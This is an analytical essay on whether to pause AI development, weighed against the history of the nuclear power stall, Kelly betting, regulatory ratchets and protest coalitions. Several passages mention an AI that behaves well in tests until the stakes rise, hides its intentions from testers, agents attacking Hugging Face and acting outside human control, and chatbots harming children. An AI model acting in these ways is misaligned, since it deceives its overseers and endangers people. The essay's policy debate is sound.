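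Aaronson is right that the activists caused harm they did not foresee, but he exaggerates its size. The 640 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in Heninger's coal case are less than 2% of what the world now emits each year from fossil fuels. Counting the reactors that other countries did not build would raise the share, but the movement was only one cause of the stall in any country. One of Aaronson's readers wrote that many activists expected oil to run out soon and so could not have foreseen a century of rising emissions.

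Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied the following month in an essay called *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts everything Aaronson wrote about nuclear power, and thinks going ahead at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls and saved tens of thousands of people a year from pollution. He sees the same harmful over-caution in housing and medical research, but treats AI as an exception for two reasons.

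Alexander's first reason is that people may judge a case by its details as well as its category. If Osama bin Laden were building a laboratory to make a supervirus, the fact that people have usually been wrong to fear new technology would not justify letting him continue. Aircraft and reactors fail in ways that engineers can see and limit, whereas Alexander fears that a faulty AI could pretend to work well until there were millions of copies of it. He admits that opponents of every technology argue that it is a special case, so he relies more on his second reason, which comes from gambling theory.

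### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet any amount once a day on a coin toss, with a 75% chance of doubling the stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything each day gives the highest average result. Starting with $1,000, five such bets leave an average of about $7,600. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of losing at least once in five bets is 76%. The average is high only because the gambler ends up with $32,000 in the other 24% of cases.

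The Kelly rule gives the share of one's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. For an even-money bet b is 1, so the share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Putanumonit's *Kelly bet on everything* (2020) gives the example of staking 10% on a 55% chance. With Alexander's 75% coin, the gambler should stake 0.75 − 0.25, or half.

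The formula comes from the way money multiplies over repeated bets. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the gambler wins a share p of the time, so the logarithm of the money grows on average by

p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

per bet. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero and solving for f gives the Kelly rule. The table shows the result for the 75% coin.

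| Share staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50% | certain ruin eventually |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but long-run growth falls once the stake exceeds half the gambler's money. A gambler who stakes 90% each time will almost certainly lose nearly everything, even with a very favourable coin.

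Alexander thinks of science and technology as a series of favourable bets. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were losses, but society staked only part of what it had and mostly recovered. He regards a technology that could destroy the world as a bet of everything society has. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some would die in accidents and the rest would be rich and safe. Ten like AI, at the same odds, would give one chance in 1,024 of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone would be dead.

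### What the Kelly argument leaves open

Several of Alexander's readers pointed out that the Kelly rule is the right guide to a person's own good only if they have logarithmic utility, meaning they gain the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth. Someone who valued every dollar equally should stake everything each time and accept almost certain ruin. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* lists the appeal to repeated betting among the bad arguments for the rule. Over many bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who consistently stakes a different share, but this doesn't settle whether a person should aim for that.

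The Kelly rule also forbids too much if applied strictly. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so no chance of it is small enough to accept. Even an unlimited prize makes no difference, because as b grows the formula approaches f = p, which is less than 1 for any bet one could lose. A society that strictly followed the rule could never have tried vaccination, which Alexander gives as an example of a technology with a tiny chance of killing everybody. He writes that people should sometimes take such risks, so he must be relying on the chance of disaster with AI being large, and the Kelly rule can't be used to estimate that chance.

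The 1,023 in 1,024 figure assumes that each of the ten technologies has a 50% chance of ending the world. If the chance were 1%, people would survive all ten about 90% of the time. Another reader asked how Alexander differed from opponents of nuclear power, who probably gave similar odds for their own disaster. The best answer is that the worst plausible accident at a power plant was bounded, and critics could have worked this out at the time. But that shows only that AI's worst case is larger, not that it is likely.

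Some readers thought the Kelly rule favoured continuing with AI, because developers can release one system, see how it behaves, and risk more if it goes well. This is good advice as long as failures are visible and survivable. Alexander fears a system that behaves well while the stakes are low because it is waiting for them to rise. Its developers would learn very little from early successes. So the two sides disagree about whether testing would reveal a dangerous system, and the history of reactors cannot settle that.

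Another objection was that refusing to develop AI also means betting everything. Alexander has some sympathy with this. Later in 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would collapse or decline badly within a century at more than 50%. He concluded that short, well-designed pauses could be worthwhile but that never building AI would be a mistake. A pause avoids betting everything only if people can end it.

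### How much risk would justify a delay

A simpler comparison doesn't need the Kelly rule. A pause is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it delays, where the harm prevented is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. With the German reactors, both of those numbers were small relative to the losses from closing them. With AI, the catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people alive, so lowering its chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

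The benefits that a pause would delay are also much larger than those of nuclear power. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths by speeding up medical research, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, thirty times Heninger's highest figure for the American nuclear stall. Opponents of a long pause expect much larger benefits, including cures for ageing and incomes many times higher than today's.

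How much a pause must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile depends on how many deaths AI would otherwise prevent. Suppose a pause lasts ten years, and the AI it delays would have prevented a tenth of all deaths in that time. Then 60 million more people would die, and the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance by 3.75 points. For a one-year pause, the figures are a tenth as large. The calculation favours going ahead by assuming that the benefits would arrive at once, but it favours a pause by leaving out any gains in income. People could also still use existing models during a pause.

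These thresholds are low for someone who shares Alexander's 20% estimate and high for someone who thinks the danger is one in a million. Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. One of his readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance from AI below 30%, so by his own standard Aaronson ought to oppose it. Alexander and Aaronson agree about nuclear power and much of the reasoning, and differ mainly in the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. We can at least count reactor accidents, but there is no such record for AI, and expert estimates of the danger differ by several orders of magnitude.

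The decision depends on how much a pause would change the probability of catastrophe, which is harder to estimate than the probability itself. A person could think extinction 20% likely and still oppose a pause that would lower it only to 19.9%. Nora Belrose expects a pause to raise the chance of catastrophe by shifting development to less careful countries. If she is right, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason not to pause.

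Counting future generations would change the result far more than any of these adjustments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, if everyone who might ever live counts equally, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point could justify delaying technology by more than ten million years. Opponents of a long pause reply that this treats people alive today as replaceable, since by this reasoning their deaths would hardly matter as long as others came after them. One can give some weight to future people without accepting Bostrom's conclusion, but even a modest weight greatly lowers the thresholds above.

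This reasoning applies only to dangers that could be unlimited. Alexander reads Aaronson as arguing mainly against people who would ban AI because it might spread misinformation or manipulate its users. These harms are bounded, so the nuclear estimates are a fair warning against banning AI to prevent them. Anyone who wants to halt AI because of such harms has to show that the harms outweigh the medical and economic benefits. The German government never showed this for its reactors.

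## The argument that a pause would become broad and permanent

Weighing the downsides of a one-year or ten-year pause means assuming that it will end on time. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, doubted that it would. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm and left that question to others in the debate that Ben West organised. He focused on an indefinite pause, which he thought campaigners might bring about even if they asked only for a temporary one.

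### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone, and that have no fixed or predictable end date. The restrictions need not be permanent. He defines advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose such a pause.

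The figure covers every route to an indefinite pause, including laws never meant to be temporary, so it is not the chance that a six-month pause would become permanent. When a reader took him to think this very likely, he replied that he had called it only somewhat plausible.

Barnett sorted some past cases into pauses that ended and pauses that lasted, though he did not calculate the range from them. Scientists soon ended the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that they had begun in 1974, and the 2014 American moratorium on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, also ended. A pause in above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning may never end. The nuclear test example is weaker than it looks, because the pause failed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty.

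Governments could impose an indefinite pause outright, out of the kind of fear people now feel about human cloning. They could also keep extending a temporary pause, and Barnett's example is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in March 2011. Or they could regulate so strictly that they never need a ban, as he thinks American regulators did with nuclear power, whose US capacity has barely grown since 1990. He adds that a pause would attract supporters with their own reasons to keep it, such as workers afraid for their jobs, and that the people who first asked for it would not control when it ended.

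The American case meets his definition, since the stall lasted for decades and had no end date. But American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s largely because they lacked customers and money, and strict rules then made it harder for the industry to recover. AI companies have plenty of both, so a similar stall in AI would depend much more on rules.

### A ban with no natural end

Barnett expects officials to extend a temporary ban by default because he knows of no way to prove, in a strict sense, that a new AI system is safe. Many supporters of a pause worry about a system that hides its intentions even under close examination, and passing a test is weak evidence that such a system is safe. If the law required companies to prove safety before release, Barnett doubts they could do so in six months and thinks they might not manage it for decades or even centuries.

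A pause would become broad and permanent if the law demanded proof of safety, but laws seldom do. The scientists who paused work on recombinant DNA resumed it after agreeing on precautions for the riskier experiments, without proving any of them harmless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor when it judges the chance of a serious accident low enough. The thresholds OpenAI proposed in November 2026 also call for adequate safeguards, not proof.

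Some supporters of a pause do want something close to proof of safety. David Manheim wrote in reply to Barnett that restrictions should continue forever on any system that nobody could rigorously show to be safe. He regarded this as a permanent safety standard and objected to calling it a ban on AI, since he would allow systems that met it.

A pause law could therefore reduce the risk of drift by stating in advance what would end the pause. But those conditions are hardest to set for the people most worried that AI systems will deceive their testers. If a dangerous system would behave well in any test, they have little reason to accept any test as grounds for lifting the pause.

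### Germany's moratorium

The terms of Germany's March 2011 moratorium matter because Germany is Barnett's only example of a temporary halt to nuclear power that became permanent. Merkel's government was suspending its own recent relaxation of the rules. Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that the moratorium deferred for three months the decision to let all 17 reactors run for an average of 12 more years.

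The stricter rules dated from 2002, when parliament put into law an agreement the government had reached with the utilities two years earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency's profile *Germany 2011* (2011) explains that the law banned new plants and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate. The allowances corresponded to an average lifetime of 32 years. Companies could transfer them between plants, so nobody could predict exactly when a given plant would close.

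Parliament raised these amounts in December 2010 and cancelled the increase in August 2011. The 2011 law restored the 2002 amounts and added a fixed closing date for each plant, according to *Operating times*, a page from BASE, Germany's federal office for the safety of nuclear waste.

| Law | Electricity allowed | Last reactor to close |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Enough for an average life of 32 years | About 2021 |
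| December 2010 | Enough for about 12 more years on average | 2036 |
| August 2011 | The 2002 amounts again | 2022 |

The 2036 date comes from Enerdata's *Germany will abandon nuclear power by 2022*. The 2021 date is a rough estimate that adds 32 years to 1988 and 1989, when the last three German reactors began operating. On these dates, Merkel's reversal shortened the newest reactors' operating lives by 14 years compared with the law she had just passed, and by almost nothing compared with the 2002 law.

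The eight oldest reactors fit Barnett's description better. According to BASE, the moratorium was officially a three-month safety review. Seven reactors closed for it, and neither they nor an eighth, which had already been out of service for years, ever received permission to run again. For the seven, a temporary halt became permanent. But according to Global Issues, they opened in the mid and late 1970s, so most had already run for about as long as the 2002 law intended.

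The German case therefore looks mainly like an old policy resuming. *Nuclear Power in Germany*, by the industry's own World Nuclear Association, also uses the word "reintroduced" for the 2011 decision. Barnett's point still partly holds, because a three-month suspension was enough to undo a three-month-old law and gave opponents of nuclear power a chance to bring back a ban that parliament had passed before. The new ban was also stricter than the original because it set dates.

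No country has an earlier ban on AI to return to, so supporters of a temporary pause would have to build a majority for a permanent one from scratch. Where governments halted nuclear plants without an earlier phase-out policy, the halts did not automatically become permanent. The American regulator started issuing operating licences again within a year of Three Mile Island, and Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut after Fukushima. These are only two cases, and Japan's restarts have been slow.

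### Fifty years of environmental review

James Pethokoukis reaches a similar conclusion in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, but his example is the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law behind the environmental reviews that delayed reactors after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. He argues that the law's costs were obvious almost from the start. The Tellico Dam in Tennessee, begun three years before the law took effect, was finished only in 1979, and became famous for a dispute over the snail darter, a rare fish found in the river in 1973. The Trans-Alaska Pipeline also suffered long delays. Yet half a century later, Pethokoukis writes, politicians had made only small changes to the law.

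The dam is not the best illustration, because the Supreme Court case over the fish relied on a different law, the Endangered Species Act, and Congress ended the dispute by exempting the dam. His general point holds up better, although the White House has since withdrawn the common rules on environmental reviews, a step that took 55 years.

Pethokoukis also cites the law professor Eric Goldman, who predicts that rules on generative AI will reinforce themselves. Compliance costs will drive out small companies, and the few that remain will become so powerful that regulators feel they must intervene again, which will raise costs further. In this version of the ratchet, officials tighten rules because the industry has become concentrated, whereas nuclear regulators tightened them after accidents and from fear of blame. Goldman expected American regulators to treat AI much more aggressively than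 they treated the internet in the 1990s, when they largely left it alone. But in 2026 Washington was still refusing to slow AI by regulation, so this cycle has hardly begun at the federal level.

### Cheap computing and the police state

Reactors are large, slow to build and impossible to hide, whereas the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. Barnett therefore thinks an indefinite pause would need far more force than the nuclear stall did. He reasons from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does that people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. A reader pointed out that this assumes training methods will one day be as efficient as human learning, and Barnett replied that he had said only "eventually".

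Making chips more expensive would help only for a time. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. At that rate, if an international ban raised chip prices by 1,000%, or elevenfold, they would be back where they started in seven to ten years. Better software would speed this up. By one estimate that Barnett cites, the computing that image-recognition programs needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months.

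The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $1 billion when a pause begins, and shows what the same run would cost later if the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

| Software progress during the pause | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $63 million | $4 million |
| Requirement halves every 3 years | $6 million | $38,000 |
| Requirement halves every 9 months | $6,000 | 4 cents |

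The four-cent figure is too low to take literally, but the estimates vary widely depending on whether researchers keep improving software during a pause. If they stop, a government could still enforce the pause after 20 years by monitoring spending of a few million dollars. If they continue at the old rate, it might have to monitor ordinary computers within ten years. Barnett thinks stopping this research would require a global monitoring system and police able to suppress what is normally free speech. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state.

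He also expects governments to have strong reasons to cheat. Rich countries cannot even stop tax havens, although they all want the revenue, and the rewards for developing AI would be far larger. He concedes that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he found the arguments for expecting one abstract and unsupported by the behaviour of real systems. That objection is weaker now that hundreds of AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, though their attack fell far short of the catastrophe he had in mind.

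In a note added to the start of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose gives two objections to a pause. She thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause that works. If they did, she thinks the global government needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny much more likely, and that this would be worse than no pause. In the comments she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from AI that engineers had failed to control at 1% to 2%. Her conclusion depends heavily on both numbers, and she did not derive either. Someone who shared Alexander's 20% estimate for AI and thought an inspection treaty carried a 2% risk of tyranny would reach the opposite conclusion.

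Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, replied that governments would almost certainly rather give up a pause than submit to a world dictatorship. Barnett answered that this fitted his argument, since a pause that governments abandon is not feasible either. But a pause can't both collapse under competitive pressure and last for centuries. Belrose herself expects that countries outside an agreement would catch up and force the others to lift their restrictions, perhaps too fast. If she is right, the leaky pause she considers most realistic would be temporary, and only a much stricter one would risk becoming permanent.

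### Heninger's reply

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger answered Barnett and Belrose by asking readers to imagine telling an American in 1978 that no reactor started from then on would be finished until 2023. The American might have guessed that a nuclear war had destroyed the country's industry, that the economy had collapsed, or that a world authority created to control nuclear weapons had become tyrannical. None of these happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules, new plants stopped being worth building, and Americans kept getting richer from other industries.

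Heninger accepts nearly all of Barnett's account of how regulation works. He writes that people should not be surprised if regulation of a frightening technology ratchets up, slowing the technology and then stopping it. But he disagrees that this would be a disaster, saying, "This is not death or dystopia—it's normal."

Heninger also doubts that research would simply move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which take a long time to build up and need skilled people, capital, stable laws and the hope of profit. Countries that ignore international rules rarely offer all of these. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West. He sees the same pattern in nuclear weapons. About ten countries have them, but only the United States and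 France developed them independently, and the weapons of India, Pakistan and North Korea are roughly like those the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing one, so he thinks governments will find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread.

He expects software progress to slow sharply in a long pause as money and talent leave for other fields, which would put AI nearer the top row of the table than the bottom. This is plausible for expensive research, but less certain for the small-scale work that Barnett thinks drives most software improvements, because a few people with ordinary equipment can do it.

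Barnett and Heninger disagree less about how long a pause could last than their conclusions suggest. Barnett accepts that a ratchet within existing institutions might produce a 50-year pause, but thinks a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Heninger's historical cases also last about 50 years, and he calls them useful evidence for a pause of 100. He doubts that a police state would sustain a pause for 1,000 years any better than ordinary rules, because each generation has to persuade the next that an institution is worth keeping. He thinks force is a poor substitute for that belief, as it was in the Soviet Union.

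One of Heninger's readers noted that his list left out bans that failed. Americans went on drinking during Prohibition, illegal drugs remain widely available, and people still share pirated films. The reader thought that these were much easier to hide than nuclear power. Whether AI would be as hard to develop in secret as nuclear power depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper, which can't be learned from the historical cases.

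Another reader objected to the word "dystopia". Fifty years is long enough for him and most of the people he loves to die of old age. If advanced AI could have prevented those deaths, he was not sure that muddling along was much better than catastrophe. Heninger can reply that nobody knows whether AI would prevent them. But the nuclear stall is a poor guide to how bad a long AI pause would be, because no one expected reactors to keep people alive indefinitely.

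### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

Barnett also expects a pause to become permanent because of the compute overhang, the stock of unused computing power that might allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump that officials would risk by ending it, so he expects them to keep putting it off. Belrose calculates that if the performance of AI chips for their price doubles every two and a half years, systems would be 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. She regards sudden jumps as the source of almost all the danger from uncontrolled AI, because developers would have little time to test a system and correct it.

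She argues that lifting the limits gradually would only partly solve this. The hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster during that time than it would have without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban during which chips kept improving, then looked for overhangs in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines. He found none. One reader thought several of his examples showed an overhang. Heninger replied that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like one.

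Nuclear power is a useful test because engineers kept designing reactors that almost nobody built, and no sudden jump followed. Heninger notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that China's small pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, follows a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. An experimental Chinese molten-salt reactor likewise follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the late 1960s, so the designs had been available for half a century. A commenter on his survey called this a "design overhang" but expected slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce, mines and factories.

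Recent attempts to build reactors fit that prediction. Vogtle's suppliers, for example, were inexperienced. Some of the new designs need a fuel that the United States does not yet produce on a commercial scale, according to The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*. New designs are therefore a longer-term bet, and technology companies that need nuclear electricity soon buy it from operating plants or pay to extend the life of old plants or restart them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found.

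An industry can thus restart mothballed capacity quickly, but rebuilding lost capacity is slow. Chips in a data centre are more like a mothballed plant. During a pause on training, companies would still use them to run existing models, and could switch them to training as soon as the pause ended. A reader of Heninger's survey made the related point that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The slow return of nuclear power therefore gives little reassurance that AI would also recover slowly from a pause that leaves chipmakers alone, as most of the proposals that Belrose criticised in 2023 did.

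The "hardwired" pause that researchers proposed in October 2026 would stop the production of training chips and phase out existing ones. This should remove most of the overhang, but chipmakers might then lose skills and suppliers, as reactor builders did. Judging by nuclear power, the pause could outlast its legal end by years because nobody would be ready to start again. Barnett expected the opposite obstacle, that officials would fear a restart would be too fast.

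### The cost of small rules

Most AI rules that American legislators have passed are much milder than a pause, but people who expect regulation to keep tightening object to them as the first step toward a broad and permanent one. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and report the results.

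Two non-profits already run similar tests, and Alexander put their annual budgets at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million because it pays higher salaries. Training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He thought the next demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

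Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2% cost would reduce the ratio to 9.8. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, it would shrink by 0.9%, or three to six days.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that this holds only if safety work is "strictly separable" from everything else a company does. He gave the example of Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thought slowed the business by much more than that. Alexander answered in the comments that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan was willing to accept 1% to 2% as the extra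 cost, but he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, which a percentage of cost doesn't capture.

Krishnan has the stronger argument on this point. Suppose a rule made every developer hold a finished model for a month before release. Testing costs would hardly change, but the American lead would shrink by a month, five to nine times as much as Alexander's 2% implies. Similarly, inspectors' wages cost reactor builders little compared with the work that inspections interrupted. But nuclear regulators did the most damage by changing the rules for half-built plants. The laws whose cost Alexander estimated require tests and reports, so a developer that passed its tests would have nothing to rebuild.

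They also disagree about what the small rules lead to. Krishnan thinks "the regulatory ratchet is real", and cites banking after 2008, aviation after the September 2001 attacks, and drug regulation. Alexander concedes that activists start with small requests and then make larger ones. But he argues that governments overreact to disasters, so a low-burden rule that halved the chance of an early disaster could prevent much harsher rules later. The history of American reactors gives his theory limited support. Reactors already had strict safety rules before Three Mile Island, and their owners still faced many more afterwards.

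Alexander had suggested that even a small incident, such as faulty AI code bringing down a few websites, could cause a panic. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of his argument, and it was more serious than his example. Two months later, six technology companies accepted outside auditors, one of the two further demands he had expected. But they did so in a voluntary accord, a much milder response than he feared and a weak start to a ratchet.

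## Allies with other aims: reactors then, data centres now

Barnett expected a pause to attract supporters with their own reasons to keep it. The anti-nuclear movement is a partial test of this, because its members joined for very different reasons and many came to want more than they had first asked for.

### Who opposed the reactors

The winegrowers around Wyhl were mostly conservative, with no history of protest. They feared that steam from the cooling towers would bring fog to the valley and spoil the grapes. Students from Freiburg, many of them on the radical left, joined them on the occupied site, along with Alsatians from across the Rhine who were fighting a lead works on their own side. In New Hampshire, the Clamshell Alliance brought together Seabrook residents, who had voted against the plant at a town meeting, with environmentalists and Quaker pacifists who trained the others in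 non-violence.

Scientists supplied much of the American movement's technical case. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that the permitted radiation dose to the public should be cut to a tenth of its level. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which began that year as a protest against military research at MIT, later questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission began long hearings on the question in 1972, and some of its own experts testified that they shared these doubts.

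Opponents of nuclear weapons brought experience and numbers to the campaign against reactors. Many saw reactors and bombs as one industry, since reactors make plutonium. But after NATO decided in December 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe, many German activists moved to the campaign against the missiles, and in the United States the nuclear freeze movement drew away people who had marched after Three Mile Island. Construction unions mostly stayed out of the coalition because reactors gave their members work.

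All these people could agree that a utility should not build a particular plant. A winegrower and a Maoist student might oppose the plant for incompatible reasons and never have to settle their disagreement.

### From safer plants to no plants

In 1966 the board of the Sierra Club, then the best-known American conservation group, accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon to keep Pacific Gas & Electric out of a stretch of sand dunes nearby. David Brower, the club's director, fought the deal, lost his job in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth. By 1974 the club opposed all new reactors until the government had dealt with safety and waste. Gofman's position changed more quickly, and he was calling for a moratorium on new plants within about two years of asking for a lower radiation dose limit.

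The Union of Concerned Scientists has kept pressing for safer plants and has never made abolition its goal. Some of those who did come to favour abolition had learned alarming things, especially from the cooling hearings, while others may have moved towards their allies' position. A campaign for safer plants also offered little to people who didn't want a plant nearby, so a group that needed local members had a reason to demand more than safety.

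The coalition's demands widened more than the laws it won. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have restricted reactors unless two-thirds of the legislature found them safe. Days earlier the legislature had passed a milder law that barred new plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of their waste, partly to persuade voters that the proposition was unnecessary. The federal government still has no permanent store for the waste, so this compromise, won by the coalition's moderate wing, has kept new plants out of California for half a century.

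The movement also lost members because it widened. At Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe, militants fought the police in 1976, and the fighting put off many people who had admired Wyhl. The Clamshell Alliance split in 1978, when some of its leaders accepted the state's offer of a legal rally at Seabrook and others wanted another occupation. Herbert Gruhl, a conservative who helped found the German Greens, left in 1981 because the party had moved too far to the left for him. When the Greens entered government, they agreed to a slow phase-out, and activists who had demanded immediate closure denounced them.

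### How mixed motives affect when a restriction ends

Whether extra allies make a restriction last longer depends on who has to act to end it. Suppose only one group supports a law, and it will lose interest once it gets what it wants. If it has a 70% chance of getting that within ten years, there is a 30% chance that it will still support the law after ten years.

Now suppose three groups support the law for separate reasons, each with the same 70% chance. If the law has no end date and any one dissatisfied group can block repeal, the law survives unless all three are satisfied:

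1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the law instead expires after ten years, and renewing it takes at least two dissatisfied groups, its chance of survival is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

With three groups, the open-ended law is more than twice as likely to last as with one, but the expiring law is less likely to last. These numbers are invented, and real groups' fortunes are not independent. Still, Barnett's worry fits open-ended laws much better than expiring ones. California's waste law is open-ended, while the German moratorium of 2011 was formally an expiring one.

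### The London march and a Californian lawsuit

The coalition against AI is at an early stage. At the end of February 2026, people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group with a different demand from a pause. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Pull the Plug's founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to an Extinction Rebellion text that Salleh (2026) reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, Mad Youth Organize, Blaksox and Assemble also helped.

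About 300 people were at the march at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Many marchers talked about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work, and a musician wanted the state to license legitimate uses. Others feared human extinction. The environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the march. *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (Jessop, 2026) reported that the charity was coordinating two days of protests against data centres that weekend.

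Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Da Rui and Fournes later wrote that people who had come because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause, unprompted, at the closing discussion. But they had just spent an afternoon marching with PauseAI, so it is hard to know how long the agreement lasted or how many other people would share it.

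In November 2026 four American groups with different concerns went further and made a joint legal demand. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that their complaint relies on recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control, and on the companies' own warnings about human extinction. The head of the Heat Initiative spoke mainly about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide.

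Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future". Engineers might one day satisfy the first condition, but even a perfectly safe AI system would not meet the second, which is about democracy and the distribution of wealth. Aroneanu is an ally adding a condition for ending a pause before any pause exists, roughly as Barnett predicted, though his statement does not have the force of a court order.

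### PauseAI's answer to the fear of drift

Da Rui and Fournes respond to the objection that a mass movement will "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI" and do harm. They accept that this could happen and rely on organisation to prevent it. Every national chapter signs a charter and a code of conduct, and uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. Local groups pass press requests upward. The movement has one demand, a treaty, and avoids association with general hostility to technology, because its leaders think a Luddite reputation would take a long time to shed. They also promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence.

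These rules control PauseAI's message better than they control why people join. In the comments, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He added that when data centres come up in conversations with politicians, volunteers bring the discussion back to extinction. Even so, a politician who responds to the number of members may find that a law on jobs or copyright would satisfy many of them, and then has less reason to support a treaty.

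The licence does not bind PauseAI US, and one commenter doubted that the public would tell the two organisations apart. Another relayed the argument that companies would capture any movement or law, as American railways came to dominate the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created to regulate them. A third replied that this warning applies to regulators in general, whether or not a popular movement asked for them. PauseAI answered that a clear demand and well-drafted policy make capture easier to notice.

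The Clamshell Alliance also had strict rules, including compulsory training in non-violence, but still broke up over tactics. Its rules could not settle what to do when the state offered half of what members wanted. PauseAI has not yet faced a comparable offer.

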